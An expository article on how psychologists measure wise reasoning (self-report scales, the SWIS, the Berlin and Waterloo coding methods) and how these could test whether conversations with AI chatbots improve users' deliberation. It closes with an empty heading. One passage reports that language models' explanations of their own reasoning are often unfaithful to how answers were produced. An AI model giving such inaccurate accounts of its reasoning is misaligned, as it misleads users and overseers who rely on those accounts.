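# Measures of Wise Reasoning as Tests of AI-Assisted Deliberation

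## What is wise reasoning, and why measure it when people deliberate with AI?

Psychologists use "wise reasoning" to mean thinking about a difficult situation with intellectual humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, attention to other people's perspectives, and a search for compromise. They measure how someone works through a problem, such as a family quarrel or a conflict at work, not which conclusion they reach. The research began in the 1970s as an attempt to find out what makes a person wise. Now that people talk over hard personal decisions with AI systems, the same measures could be used to test whether these conversations help or harm their thinking.

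In a hypothetical case, Maya's father is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice since the spring. Maya thinks he should move into a care home. Her brother wants him to stay in his own house, which their father has always said he wants. One evening Maya discusses the decision with an AI chatbot for an hour, and the next day she has to write to her brother.

### Why accuracy cannot score Maya's decision

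A researcher can't mark the chatbot's answer to Maya's question right or wrong, as they could if she had asked what a care home costs and they looked up the price. Her father's safety and his independence both matter, and there is no common unit for comparing them. She also lacks relevant facts, such as how likely he is to fall again and how he would take to living among strangers. Waiting to see what happens won't settle the question either, because if he moves and is miserable, nobody will ever learn how another year at home would have gone.

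Psychologists call such problems ill-structured. Brienza, Kung and colleagues (2018), in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, describe them as problems with value trade-offs, incomplete information, or unclear goals or means, and note that formal logic is better suited to well-structured problems. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, use the word "intractable" for problems that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimization, and list several features that can make a problem intractable. Many of them apply to Maya's problem. Her values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on one scale. The move may be transformative, because life in the home could change what her father wants, which makes his present wishes an uncertain guide to his later ones. The situation is also nonstationary, since his health is changing while the family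 argues.

Researchers are interested in scoring how Maya thought about the problem because two easily collected measures, her satisfaction with the conversation and whether the siblings ended up agreeing, can mislead. A chatbot that took her side all evening could leave her very satisfied, and her brother might agree only because he is tired of arguing.

### The components of wise reasoning

*Wisdom Reconsidered* (Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four core features of wisdom as the definition above.

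| Component | Meaning | How it might sound in Maya's thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Recognising that one's knowledge is limited and that one's beliefs may be wrong | "I only see Dad at weekends, so I may be misjudging how he copes the rest of the time." |
| Recognition of uncertainty and change | Seeing that the situation could unfold in several ways and may not stay as it is | "He might settle in or he might hate it, and what he needs this winter may not be what he needs next year." |
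| Perspective-taking | Considering how the situation looks to the other people in it, which does not imply getting their view right | "To my brother this may look like breaking a promise, and to Dad like the two of us giving up on him." |
| Search for compromise | Looking for a way forward that meets the concerns of more than one side | "We could try a month's stay first, and agree now on what would make us think again." |

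These four thoughts don't determine whether the father should move. Maya could press for the care home whether she had all of them or none.

Researchers divide wise reasoning differently. Brienza and colleagues count seven aspects, most of which fit under the four headings in the table. Only one, taking an outsider's viewpoint, has no obvious place there. Maya would do this if she asked herself what a neighbour with no stake in the quarrel would think of it. Smith and colleagues treat such self-distancing separately, as something that may precede and encourage the four features.

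The four features do not cover everything people mean by wisdom. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* describes the common wisdom model as a synthesis of many researchers' views. The model has a cognitive part and a moral part, and the four features belong to the cognitive part, so a high score doesn't show that someone has good intentions. Researchers have also begun to study when features of wisdom are maladaptive, according to the entry on wisdom in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

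### Where the idea comes from

As a graduate student in the 1970s, Vivian Clayton went through ancient texts and noticed that most of the people they describe as wise were decision makers. She then asked law students, law professors and retired judges to name the characteristics of a wise person. From their answers, she concluded that wisdom consists of cognition, reflection and compassion, according to *The Science of Older and Wiser* (Korkki, 2014). Clayton also held that people use intelligence to work out how to do something, and wisdom to consider whether they should, given the consequences for themselves and others. Finding a good home with a free room is a task for intelligence, and a search engine will do much of it for Maya.

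From the 1980s, Paul Baltes and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin developed something like a test of wisdom, which they defined as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. *Wisdom* (Baltes and Staudinger, 2000) describes how a participant practises thinking aloud, hears about a fictitious person with a difficult problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and says what one might consider and do. Trained judges then rate the transcript on a seven-point scale against five criteria. Two of these, factual and procedural knowledge about life, are kinds of knowledge that any expertise requires. The Berlin group regarded the other three as specific to wisdom: seeing a life in its various contexts and across its whole span, tolerating differences in values, and recognising and managing uncertainty. They called a transcript wise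 only if it rated highly on all five, for example above 5. Even clinical psychologists, whose job is to deal with other people's life problems, averaged only 3.8.

In Robert Sternberg's *Balance Theory of Wisdom*, first published in 1998, a wise person uses intelligence and knowledge for a common good by balancing their own interests, other people's, and those of a wider community or environment, over both the short and the long term. These interests need not get equal weight. Maya's own exhaustion counts, though perhaps for less than her father's wishes. The common good determines the weights, but Sternberg grants that it has no agreed definition. This is a serious problem for measurement, because a rater can check whether Maya considered her brother's interests but has no standard for judging whether she gave them the right weight.

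Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, and his collaborators kept the Berlin group's method of scoring people's reflections but narrowed the focus from expertise about life to reasoning about a particular conflict. Participants discussed disputes between people or groups, with prompts such as what would happen next and why, and coders looked for features similar to those in the table. Brienza, Grossmann and colleagues later added the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS), a questionnaire about one real conflict that the respondent recalls. In *Navigating the Unknown*, a recent review, Grossmann and Weststrate describe the field's development as a shift from rare exemplars of wisdom to the processes that support sound judgment under uncertainty. Without that shift, the concept would be of little use for studying AI, because an hour with a chatbot is unlikely to make Maya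 a wise person but could change how she reasons about her father this week.

### What researchers ask of a score

An outcome measure is the quantity that researchers compare between groups to find out whether something had an effect. Suppose half of a large group of people in Maya's position talk to a chatbot for an hour and the other half think alone for an hour. If researchers then score everyone's reasoning, that score is the outcome measure. The name is a little confusing here because the score measures how people reason, not how things turn out for their fathers.

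Reliability means consistency. If two raters give Maya's account very different scores, those scores are mostly noise. The same is true of a questionnaire if items that should rise and fall together do not. Researchers can also check reliability by giving people the test again. Baltes and Staudinger report that when adults repeated the Berlin tasks after 12 months, the two sets of scores correlated at between .65 and .94, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

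A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Raters might agree perfectly, for instance, because they all reward long and fluent accounts. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is meant to measure, and researchers need several kinds of evidence to establish it. Brienza and colleagues tested whether their scale agreed with other measures of wise reasoning, whether scores were unaffected by people's wish to look good, and whether higher scores went with a balance between cooperative and self-protective aims. That balance is an example of a criterion, an outcome that researchers measure separately and check the score against. For Maya, a natural criterion would be whether she and her brother are on good terms six months later.

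A state is how someone reasons on one occasion, and a trait is how they tend to reason across many. Maya may be humble and even-handed about a colleague's divorce but neither about her brother. Smith and colleagues followed 499 North American adults for a year, asking them in several waves how they had thought about bad experiences. People's use of the four features varied with the situation and was less stable over time than their personality traits or well-being. The features also resembled a network of distinct habits more than signs of a single underlying quality.

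Reasoning that varies this much may be open to influence, so it makes sense to test whether a conversation with a chatbot affects it. But the same variation makes one score from one evening weak evidence of how Maya reasons in general, and her score may rise from one occasion to the next for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

### Maya's reasoning, the AI's reasoning and the text they share

Suppose the chatbot suggests to Maya that her brother may feel guilty about living so far away. She had not thought of this, and she copies the sentence into her letter. A rater who reads the letter will find perspective-taking in it but cannot tell whether Maya or the chatbot thought of it.

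A researcher could score Maya's own reasoning, the AI system's reasoning, or the text they produce together. Scores for the chatbot's replies help developers compare systems, and the quality of the finished letter matters to her brother, who will read it. But whether AI helps or harms people's reasoning depends mainly on Maya's own reasoning, which neither of those scores measures. A chatbot can give balanced replies to someone who skims them for the one line that supports her, and a crude, one-sided reply might provoke Maya into working out her brother's case for herself.

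The Berlin group ran an experiment comparing conversation between people with thinking alone. Some participants discussed a life problem with a person close to them, some imagined discussing it with a person of their choice, some had free time to think it over alone, and some simply answered. Those who had talked with someone still answered individually, so each score was for one person's answer even when two people had worked on the problem. Baltes and Staudinger report that conversation, real or imagined, raised scores by close to one standard deviation, provided that people had time afterwards to reflect on it. An increase of one standard deviation is large enough to move an average performer past roughly five in six of the comparison group.

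The result may not apply to chatbots, since a spouse or an old friend knows the person and can object in ways a chatbot may not. Two details still seem relevant. The benefit depended on time to reflect after the conversation, and someone who pastes a reply straight into a letter doesn't take that time. An imagined partner also helped, which suggests that at least part of the gain came from participants' own effort to think from another point of view. If a chatbot supplies the other point of view, Maya might not make that effort.

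### Wise machines and their users

Johnson and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists that includes Grossmann, focus mainly on the AI system's own reasoning. Their opinion article reports no experiment, but it gives the fullest account so far of how the psychology of wisdom might apply to AI.

On this account, people handle intractable problems with strategies at two levels. Object-level strategies produce candidate answers. They include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal tools such as a medical risk score. Maya has at least two rules of thumb, "put safety first" and "respect your parents' wishes", and they support opposite choices. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones. People use them to find the information a strategy needs, to choose between conflicting strategies, and to check that the result is not absurd.

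Perspectival metacognition is the name that Johnson and colleagues give to the part of this management that coordinates different viewpoints, one's own included. They list six strategies:

- intellectual humility, or awareness of what one does and does not know
- scenario flexibility, or considering the different ways in which things could unfold
- context adaptability, or noticing what makes a situation like or unlike others
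- epistemic deference, or willingness to defer to other people's expertise
- perspective seeking, or drawing on several points of view
- viewpoint balancing, or recognising and integrating interests that diverge

The overlap with the four components is large. Of the additions, deference matters most once an AI takes part. Maya defers sensibly if she accepts a geriatrician's estimate of the risk of another fall, but it is much less clear that she should defer to a chatbot's view of what she owes her father. A measure that gave credit for any deference would raise her score in both cases.

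Johnson and colleagues find the existing tests of machine wisdom too narrow. Work on metacognition in AI has mostly examined calibration, or how well a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which can only be measured on questions with right answers. Johnson and colleagues propose starting instead from the tasks that measure wise reasoning in people. Researchers would give the AI system a new and detailed dilemma and ask it to reflect on the next steps, and human raters would score the reflection on criteria fixed in advance. Other AI models could do the scoring if their scores agreed with the human raters' scores. The dilemmas should include some that an AI agent might itself face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

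They also want any evaluation to judge the process as well as the outcome. This is difficult because, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the article, models' explanations of their own reasoning are often unfaithful to the reasoning that produced the answer. A score for a written reflection therefore primarily measures the writing. This is also true of people to some extent, since psychologists disagree about how much access anyone has to the causes of their own decisions.

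Johnson and colleagues leave open how wise AI would affect the people who use it. Users might offload their metacognitive work and become less wise, or the AI might act as a "cognitive prosthetic" that makes them wiser in practice. The two could look identical at first, because in both cases Maya ends up with a thoughtful letter. Giving her a new problem to work through without the chatbot would help to separate them. If she has learned something, part of it should carry over, whereas if she has only handed the work over, she should do no better than before, and possibly worse. But a study that tested Maya only without the chatbot would miss help that, like glasses, works only while she is using it.

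## How is wise reasoning measured?

To find out whether the chatbot affected Maya's reasoning, a researcher has to score that reasoning. Psychologists do this in three ways. They can ask people what they are like in general, in a questionnaire called a global self-report. They can ask how someone reasoned about one particular conflict, as the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS) does. Or they can have trained raters score a record of what someone says or writes about a problem, called a coded account. Scores from different instruments often agree only weakly, so the choice of instrument can change what a study finds.

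### Global self-reports

In a global self-report, participants rate how true each statement in a list is of them. This takes a few minutes, and the researcher only has to add up the answers. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) gave three of the best-known questionnaires of this kind to 170 Austrian adults and analysed what the items are about.

Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale has 39 items that measure three dimensions: how willing a person is to think deeply (cognitive), whether they look at events and their own part in them from several angles (reflective), and how warmly they feel towards others (affective). "I always try to look at all sides of a problem" is a reflective item. Many items are reverse-worded, such as "You can classify almost all people as either honest or crooked", so agreeing with them lowers the score. When 5 means full agreement,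 the researcher subtracts each answer to these items from 6, so a 4 becomes a 2. The final score is the average of the three dimension averages.

Ardelt reverse-worded every cognitive item to make it harder for people to present themselves well, but Glück and colleagues point out that rejecting an unwise statement is not the same as accepting a wise one. For example, people who reject the reflective item "Things often go wrong for me by no fault of my own" get the same high score whether they see their own share in their troubles or believe that nothing ever goes wrong for them.

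Webster's Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale has 40 items, eight each on openness, humour, handling emotions, reminiscence and critical life experience. People answer on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher sums the answers. One of the humour items is "I can chuckle at personal embarrassments". Nearly all the items on life experience, such as "I have overcome many painful events in my life", concern what a person has been through, so Maya would gain points for a hard life whether or not she had learned from it.

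The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory rests on the idea that wise people depend less on external things for their sense of self and feel less sharply divided from others. In the original ten-item version, respondents compare themselves with how they were five years ago, for example whether they are "more likely to engage in quiet contemplation". A later version drops the comparison and has 25 items on self-transcendence, such as "Whatever I do to others, I do to myself". Glück and colleagues suspect that such statements may confuse people who have never experienced self-transcendence.

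Only some of these items are similar to the four components of wise reasoning. Looking at all sides of a problem is similar to perspective-taking, but chuckling at embarrassments doesn't resemble any of the four. The questionnaires measure broader ideas of wisdom, so someone interested in a person's character may prefer them.

These questionnaires are much less suited to a study of Maya's hour with the chatbot. Oakes, Brienza and colleagues note in *Wise reasoning* that nobody knows which situations people have in mind when they answer. Maya might think of how calmly she settles disputes at work and honestly give herself full marks for looking at all sides, on the same evening that she is being unfair to her brother. One conversation also shouldn't much change a judgment that sums up years of her life. If her score did rise overnight, the most likely explanation would be that the chatbot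 had improved her opinion of herself.

Another difficulty, specific to wisdom, is that a person who sees their own limits clearly may hesitate to agree that they are good at reading subtle emotions, and so score lower than someone with fewer doubts.

### The SWIS: one recent conflict

Brienza and colleagues wanted a measure as easy to administer as a questionnaire but based on a real event. Respondents therefore begin by recalling a recent conflict, which must be a single disagreement and not a recurring problem. Maya, whose quarrel has gone on for months, would have to pick one episode, perhaps last Sunday's phone call.

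The respondent would then reconstruct the event. *Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS)* (Grossmann, 2019) includes the full script and a German edition, which has questions about when the situation began, the day of the week, the time of day, where the respondent was and what they were doing. Respondents also write down the thoughts and emotions that come to mind. These details are mainly there to bring back the memory, because people who reconstruct an event this way can give answers close to those that researchers collect while events are happening.

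Before the main questions, respondents read that none of the statements is good or bad in itself and that their answers are anonymous. They then rate 21 statements under the prompt "While this situation was unfolding, I did the following", from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The statements fall into five groups, one with five statements and the rest with four. The table below shows one statement from each group, with invented answers for Maya.

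| Group | Example item | Maya's answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' perspectives | "Put myself in the other person's shoes" | 2, 4, 2, 3 | 2.75 |
| Change and multiple outcomes | "Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved" | 4, 3, 4, 4 | 3.75 |
| Intellectual humility | "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect" | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 2.00 |
| Compromise and resolution | "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us" | 3, 3, 2, 5, 4 | 3.40 |
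| Outsider's viewpoint | "Tried to see the conflict from the point of view of an uninvolved person" | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.50 |

Her answers add up to 57, and 57 divided by 21 gives an overall score of 2.71. If the researcher instead averages the five group averages, so that the longer compromise group doesn't count for more, the score is 2.68. For their main analyses, Brienza and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the five group averages, which finds the weighted sum that best captures the differences between people. Plain averaging led to the same main results and has the advantage that the weights don't change from one sample to the next.

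A score of 2.71 is hard to interpret without knowing how others answer. *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* (Wei and Wang, 2020) used the same 21 items and averaging with 487 people, and reported a mean of 3.38 with a standard deviation of 0.72. Maya's score would be almost one standard deviation below that mean. The comparison is rough because she lives elsewhere, and because Wei and Wang studied conflicts with friends and colleagues and excluded respondents who had recalled a conflict with their family.

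#### How the items were chosen

Brienza and colleagues started with 46 statements, nine of them reverse-worded, and 404 employees answered them all. Answers to the reverse-worded statements clustered together regardless of topic, apparently because people were reacting to the negative wording, so the researchers dropped all nine. They then kept the 21 statements that fitted most clearly with the others in their group. In the next sample, they added seven statements that sounded sensible for someone in a conflict but had no theoretical link to wisdom. Answers to these either clustered separately from the others or fitted no single group.

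This gave the SWIS high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of .90 in Wei and Wang's data (alpha approaches 1 as scores on the items rise and fall together). The SWIS has no reverse-worded items, which avoids the ambiguity of Ardelt's but removes a check on careless agreement. A respondent who tends to agree with whatever they read will get a high score, and this tendency also raises alpha.

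#### Costs and gaps

The SWIS is quick and inexpensive to administer. The average respondent completed Wei and Wang's whole survey in eight and a half minutes and received 3 yuan. But the responses need screening. Of 885 participants, Wei and Wang excluded 212 who admitted to following the instructions conscientiously no more than "some of the time", and another 172 whose conflict was with a relative or had begun over a year before.

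A SWIS score depends on what Maya remembers and is willing to report. She could give herself a 5 for putting herself in her brother's shoes and still have completely misunderstood him. The score also covers only one occasion, so researchers who want to know how someone generally reasons can have them complete the scale for several conflicts and average the results.

The wording is also a problem for a decision like Maya's. The items refer to "the other person" and "both of us", and in the phone call the other person is her brother. No item mentions her father, whose life is at stake, so Maya could answer 5 to all 21 items without considering what he wants. Some items also describe interactions with the other person, such as talking about what the two have in common, and don't apply to someone thinking alone.

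Brienza and colleagues have adapted the wording. In March 2014 they had 240 people read a summary of the conflict over Crimea, write down their thoughts, and then complete the 21 items about how they had reasoned *while thinking and writing*. A similar change would let a researcher ask Maya about her hour with the chatbot instead of last Sunday's call.

### Using a strategy or approving of it

Several studies have kept the SWIS items but changed the question. Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom in Virtue*, had students think of a close relationship that was going badly, either their own or a friend's. The students spent 90 seconds describing the problems and another 90 imagining that things stayed bad or got worse. They then rated 19 strategies, most of them from the SWIS, from 1 ("very useless") to 5 ("very useful") for resolving the conflict. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in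 *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, asked the same question about all 21 SWIS items.

These ratings measure whether people approve of a strategy, which can differ from whether they use it. Maya gave herself a 2 for trying to see the conflict as an uninvolved person would, but she might well rate that strategy a 5 for usefulness, since it is obviously good advice. Conversely, if she had spent the whole phone call looking for a compromise and got nowhere, she could report a 5 for use and a 1 for usefulness.

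The changed question has the advantage that people can also answer it about a friend's conflict, in which they did nothing themselves. In the first of two studies by Huynh and colleagues, students rated the strategies as more useful for a friend's conflict (3.99 on average) than for their own (3.70). Xu and colleagues found a similar gap (3.73 and 3.50). These ratings reflect what people think would help and don't show that anyone reasoned better about a friend's conflict, though other studies with coded accounts provide evidence on that.

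Both papers mostly call what they measured "endorsement", but the full title of the paper by Huynh and colleagues refers to "wise reasoning". The difference is easy to miss when a study reports a SWIS average between 1 and 5, but the labels on the answer scale show which was measured. Labels from "not at all" to "very much" indicate reported use, while labels from "very useless" to "very useful" indicate approval.

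Rated usefulness would be a poor outcome measure for research on AI. Suppose the chatbot tells Maya several times that considering other people's points of view is valuable. She may then rate perspective-taking as very useful without having considered her brother's point of view.

### Thinking aloud: the Berlin method

Coded accounts avoid the problem of self-assessment because someone other than Maya decides how well she reasoned, but they take far more work. *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) describes the Berlin procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it.

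Participants first practise saying everything that goes through their heads. They multiply 24 by 36 aloud, name 20 animals, and describe every left and right turn they took on their way to the laboratory. If they fall silent for ten seconds, the interviewer asks them to go on. They then do two exercises with no correct answer, planning a special dinner for eight and planning a move to another city, before they hear the main problem.

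One of these problems resembles Maya's. Joyce, a 60-year-old widow, has just finished a business degree and opened her own business when she hears that her son has been left with two small children. She could give up the business and live with her son, or arrange financial help with childcare. Participants say what Joyce should do and consider, and what else they would need to know. They may ask as many questions as they like, but the interviewer doesn't answer them, because the researchers only want to learn what information people think they need.

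After transcribing the recording word for word, the researchers give it to raters, who judge it on the Berlin group's five criteria. For Joyce, these mean roughly the following:

- **Factual knowledge** is knowing about human nature and the course of lives, for example what a separation does to a family or what starting a business at 60 demands.
- **Procedural knowledge** is knowing how to handle such a problem: how to weigh costs and benefits, whom to consult, and when advice is welcome.
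- **Life-span contextualism** means seeing how work, family, age and history bear on each other and shift over time. The children will grow up, and Joyce may herself need care one day.
- **Value relativism** means recognising that Joyce's goals may differ from the speaker's, while still holding that some principles apply to everyone.
- **Uncertainty** covers both admitting that nobody can foresee how things will turn out and managing this, by deciding as well as one can and being ready to revise the decision.

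Each answer is scored on five criteria, using a seven-point scale on which 7 means very close to an ideal answer. At least two people rate each criterion. They don't know who gave the answer or what the researchers expect to find. They also learn nothing about the other four criteria until all the scoring is over, because a good general impression might otherwise raise every score.

Much of the training aims to correct bad rating habits. In one exercise, trainees rate seven vehicles for carrying heavy cargo over long distances, and learn to compare each vehicle with an ideal one instead of ranking the seven. They also rate fairy tales twice, once for being good and once for being fantastic, which shows them that a text can deserve different scores on different criteria and that a long text isn't necessarily better than a short one. Trainers warn them against being too lenient, avoiding the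 ends of the scale, letting one answer affect their rating of the next, and favouring speakers who resemble themselves. Each pair then works out what an ideal answer about Joyce would cover, such as whether the son asked for help and where Joyce would go if he remarried after she had moved in. Training for all five criteria takes six to seven days, and raters need new training for each type of problem.

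The standard for a wise response is high. In *Wisdom-related knowledge*, an early study of 60 adults, raters scored only about 5 per cent of the responses high enough to count as wise.

The method leaves out participants' own lives. Staudinger and colleagues deliberately chose fictitious people because they were interested in general knowledge about life, not in how participants apply it to themselves. Ardelt objected that an intelligent person may talk wisely about an invented problem and then act much less wisely in a similar situation of their own.

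### What will happen next? The Waterloo method

Grossmann and his collaborators ask more specific questions about a conflict. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, 199 adults from one county in Michigan read and discussed three real letters to the advice column "Dear Abby" about conflicts between siblings, friends and spouses. Each letter was 145 to 180 words long. In studies of this type, participants typically say what they think will happen next, why, and what should be done.

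None of these prompts mentions other people's feelings or a compromise, so anyone who brings them up does so unasked. But the questions are open enough that, when asked what will happen next, a confident person can predict one outcome and a more careful person can describe several. When asked what should be done, the speaker can take a side or look for a settlement.

Oakes and colleagues use another letter to show what coders look for. It comes from a woman whose husband insists on showing political news clips to their guests. If she reasoned wisely, she would recognise that she doesn't fully know why he does it and that he may not always behave this way. She would also consider how the guests see it and whether she could find a way to suit both them and her husband.

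The scoring is simpler than in Berlin. Brienza and colleagues collected written thoughts about Crimea, and two trained raters who didn't know the hypotheses scored each text 0 ("not at all"), 1 or 2 ("a great deal") on each of five features: recognising the limits of one's knowledge, recognising uncertainty and change, considering others' perspectives, searching for compromise, and seeing the importance of resolving the conflict. The researchers left out the outsider's viewpoint because everyone in the study was already an outsider to the conflict.

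#### Two answers from Maya

Suppose that a researcher puts the Waterloo prompts to Maya about her own father. On a bad day, she might write:

> He'll fall again before Christmas, because he won't use the frame and there's nobody in the house to pick him up. My brother will go on saying that Dad is fine until something terrible happens, because that way he never has to deal with it. Dad needs to move in now, while the home has a room free. My brother has to stop telling him he can stay, and if he won't, I'll arrange it myself.

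On a better day, she might write this:

> He may fall again this winter, or the frame may be enough. It depends on how his hip heals, and nobody can tell me that yet. My brother watched Mum die on a hospital ward, so a care home probably sounds like the same thing to him, and Dad may think we want to sell his house. I'd still move him. But we could pay for a carer every morning until March, put his name down for a room, and then decide together.

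A rater who scored both answers from 0 to 2 on the four components of wise reasoning might reach these results:

| Component | Bad day | Better day |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 0: no doubt about what she knows or about her own view | 1: admits a gap in her knowledge, but doesn't ask whether her own view could be wrong |
| Recognition of uncertainty and change | 0: predicts one outcome as if it were certain | 2: names two possible outcomes and what they depend on |
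| Perspective-taking | 0: mentions her brother's view only to dismiss it | 2: considers how the move looks to her brother and to her father |
| Search for compromise | 0: demands that her brother give in | 2: proposes a carer for now, a place on the list and a joint decision later |
| **Total out of 8** | **0** | **7** |

The answers are about equally long, and Maya wants her father to move in both, so neither length nor opinion explains the difference. Accuracy doesn't explain it either. Maya may be quite wrong about what care homes mean to her brother and would still get her 2 for perspective-taking, while the prediction she made on the bad day could turn out to be right.

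The scores also cover only what she wrote. If she had thought about her father's fears for an hour and left them out because they seemed obvious, the rater couldn't know.

### Agreement between raters

A second rater might score the bad day differently. Maya explains her brother's behaviour by saying he is avoiding the problem, and some raters would count this as a limited attempt to see his side and score it 1. Researchers handle such cases by adding rules to the codebook (for instance, that a hostile guess about someone's motives earns no points), having the raters practise together, and averaging any scores that still differ.

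They then report how well the raters agreed. The simplest figure is the percentage of identical scores, but it can flatter the raters. If both of them give a 0 to nearly every answer, they will agree most of the time even without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters match on 80 of 100 answers and chance alone would produce 40 matches, kappa is (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.67. For the texts about Crimea, Brienza and colleagues report values between 0.71 and 0.79.

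Other researchers report correlations, which show whether two raters put the answers in a similar order. A correlation can be perfect even if one rater is always a point harsher. Glück and colleagues used the Berlin method with ten student raters and found correlations ranging from .47 for life-span contextualism to .72 for procedural knowledge. They suspected that students, even after careful training, are less suited to the task than the middle-aged academics used elsewhere. The total score was more reliable (alpha of .85) because the ten raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. The contextualism score alone would have been a much noisier measure.

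Transcribing and rating interviews is expensive. Glück and colleagues interviewed 170 people but transcribed and rated only 94 of the interviews to save money. According to Brienza and colleagues, studies that code participants' accounts rarely have more than about 150 participants, which makes small effects hard to detect. A language model could score the accounts at a much lower cost.

### Why codebooks differ between problems

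A codebook defines each category and gives example answers for each score. The examples have to come from the problem being discussed. Maya's plan to pay for a carer until March is clearly a search for compromise, but raters who have only seen answers about Crimea would have nothing similar to compare it with. Some categories may not apply to a given problem. People discussing an election their side has lost cannot negotiate the result, so raters need to define compromise differently or leave it out. Researchers have written separate codebooks for personal reflections, dilemmas between people, conflicts between groups and election results.

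The two traditions also classify the same remark differently. Maya's proposal to wait until March "and then decide together" counts towards compromise in the table above. Berlin raters could credit it under the uncertainty criterion, because Staudinger and colleagues include postponing a decision until more is known there. They might still give her better answer a middling overall score, since it contains little factual knowledge about ageing or care.

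A score has a clear meaning only when compared with other scores for the same problem under the same codebook. If Maya scored 7 out of 8 on her father's move and 5 on a dispute at work, she might have reasoned less wisely about the dispute, or it might have offered fewer opportunities to compromise.

### The methods compared

| Method | What the participant does | How the score arises | Cost | What it misses |
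|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global self-report | Rates statements about what they are like in general | Sum or average of the answers, after reversing some items | A few minutes; no raters | How the person reasoned about any particular problem |
| SWIS, reported use | Recalls one recent conflict and rates how far they did 21 things | Average of 21 answers from 1 to 5 | Under ten minutes; no raters, but careful screening | Whether the report is true; anyone affected besides "the other person" |
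| SWIS items, rated usefulness | Recalls their own or a friend's conflict and rates how useful each strategy would be | Average of 19 or 21 answers from 1 to 5 | About the same as for reported use | Whether the person used any of the strategies |
| Coded account, Berlin | Thinks aloud about a fictitious person's life problem | Trained raters compare the transcript with an ideal answer on five criteria, from 1 to 7 | Interviews, transcription, ten or more raters and days of training | How the person handles their own life |
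| Coded account, Waterloo | Says or writes what will happen next in a conflict, why, and what should be done | Two trained raters score each feature, for example from 0 to 2 | Usually two raters and a codebook suited to the problem | Thoughts that the person doesn't express |

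## How stable are the scores, and can a short intervention change them?

Suppose Maya's SWIS score is 2.7 before her hour with the chatbot and 3.2 afterwards. The rise is evidence of the chatbot's effect only if her score would have stayed much the same without it. Scores must also be able to change, or researchers could not use them to detect an effect. The SWIS items correlate strongly with each other on any one occasion, but the same person's score can differ a good deal from one conflict to the next. Simple instructions can raise scores, though the gains tend to be smaller in larger studies.

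### Consistency within one occasion and between occasions

Brienza and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha above .90 in all their samples, so people answer the 21 items consistently within a sitting. But alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it can't show whether a person would get a similar score a month later.

To find out, they had 290 people complete the scale again at least two years later, and the two sets of scores correlated at .48. Correlations for the five groups of items ranged from .47 for compromise to .66 for the outsider's viewpoint, so the total score was no more stable than the scores for its parts, which is unusual. The global self-reports had similar correlations (.42 to .54), but only about 40 people repeated each one, too few for a useful comparison.

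If both occasions sample a person's reasoning equally well, a correlation of .48 means that lasting differences between people explain a little under half of the variance in scores on each occasion. The rest comes from the particular conflict, the person's mood, real change over the two years and error. Since the scale asks about a recent conflict, most people would have had a different one in mind the second time.

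The choice of conflict does affect the scores. Brienza and colleagues found that people reported wiser reasoning about conflicts with friends than about those at work. In *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges*, Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016) had people keep a diary of daily difficulties and scored their reflections for humility, self-transcendence, and attention to others' perspectives and compromise. The same person's reasoning varied substantially across difficulties and was wiser in social situations than in nonsocial ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cultivating Wisdom at Work* gives the example of an office intern who may in some circumstances decide more wisely than a senior supervisor.

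Scores coded from people's accounts of their own conflicts are no more stable than SWIS scores. In a training experiment described below, participants wrote about a recent conflict twice, about six weeks apart, and their coded scores also correlated at .48. Scores on the Berlin tasks were more stable over a year (.65 to .94), perhaps because the researchers choose the fictitious problems used in those tasks, whereas a person's own conflicts differ each time.

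### Averaging several occasions

Averaging Maya's scores over several conflicts would give a better picture of how she generally reasons, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much better. If one occasion has reliability r, the average of k occasions has reliability:

(k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .48 and four occasions, this gives (4 × .48) / (1 + 3 × .48) = 1.92 / 2.44, or about .79. Two occasions would give .65, and reaching .90 would take ten.

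The formula holds only if each occasion reflects the same underlying tendency equally well, and whatever else raises or lowers the score on one occasion is unrelated to what does so on the others. If Maya's four scores all came from Sunday phone calls with her brother, the same old grievance could lower all of them, which would break the second condition. Their average might be a good measure of how she reasons about her brother, but it would be a poor measure of how she reasons at work.

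#### One person's score

A single score gives only a rough estimate of a person's usual level. The standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a single score and the person's long-run average, equals the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − reliability). With the standard deviation of 0.72 that Wei and Wang found in China, it is 0.72 × √.52, or about 0.52. Maya's score of 2.71 is compatible with a usual level from about 1.7 to 3.7. Averaging her scores from four comparable occasions would halve the margin to about half a point either way.

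Her rise from 2.7 to 3.2 could also easily have happened by chance. Even if nothing lasting had changed, two scores from the same person would differ by more than half a point about half the time. She may have reasoned better on the second occasion, but nobody could tell whether the chatbot was the reason.

#### Group averages

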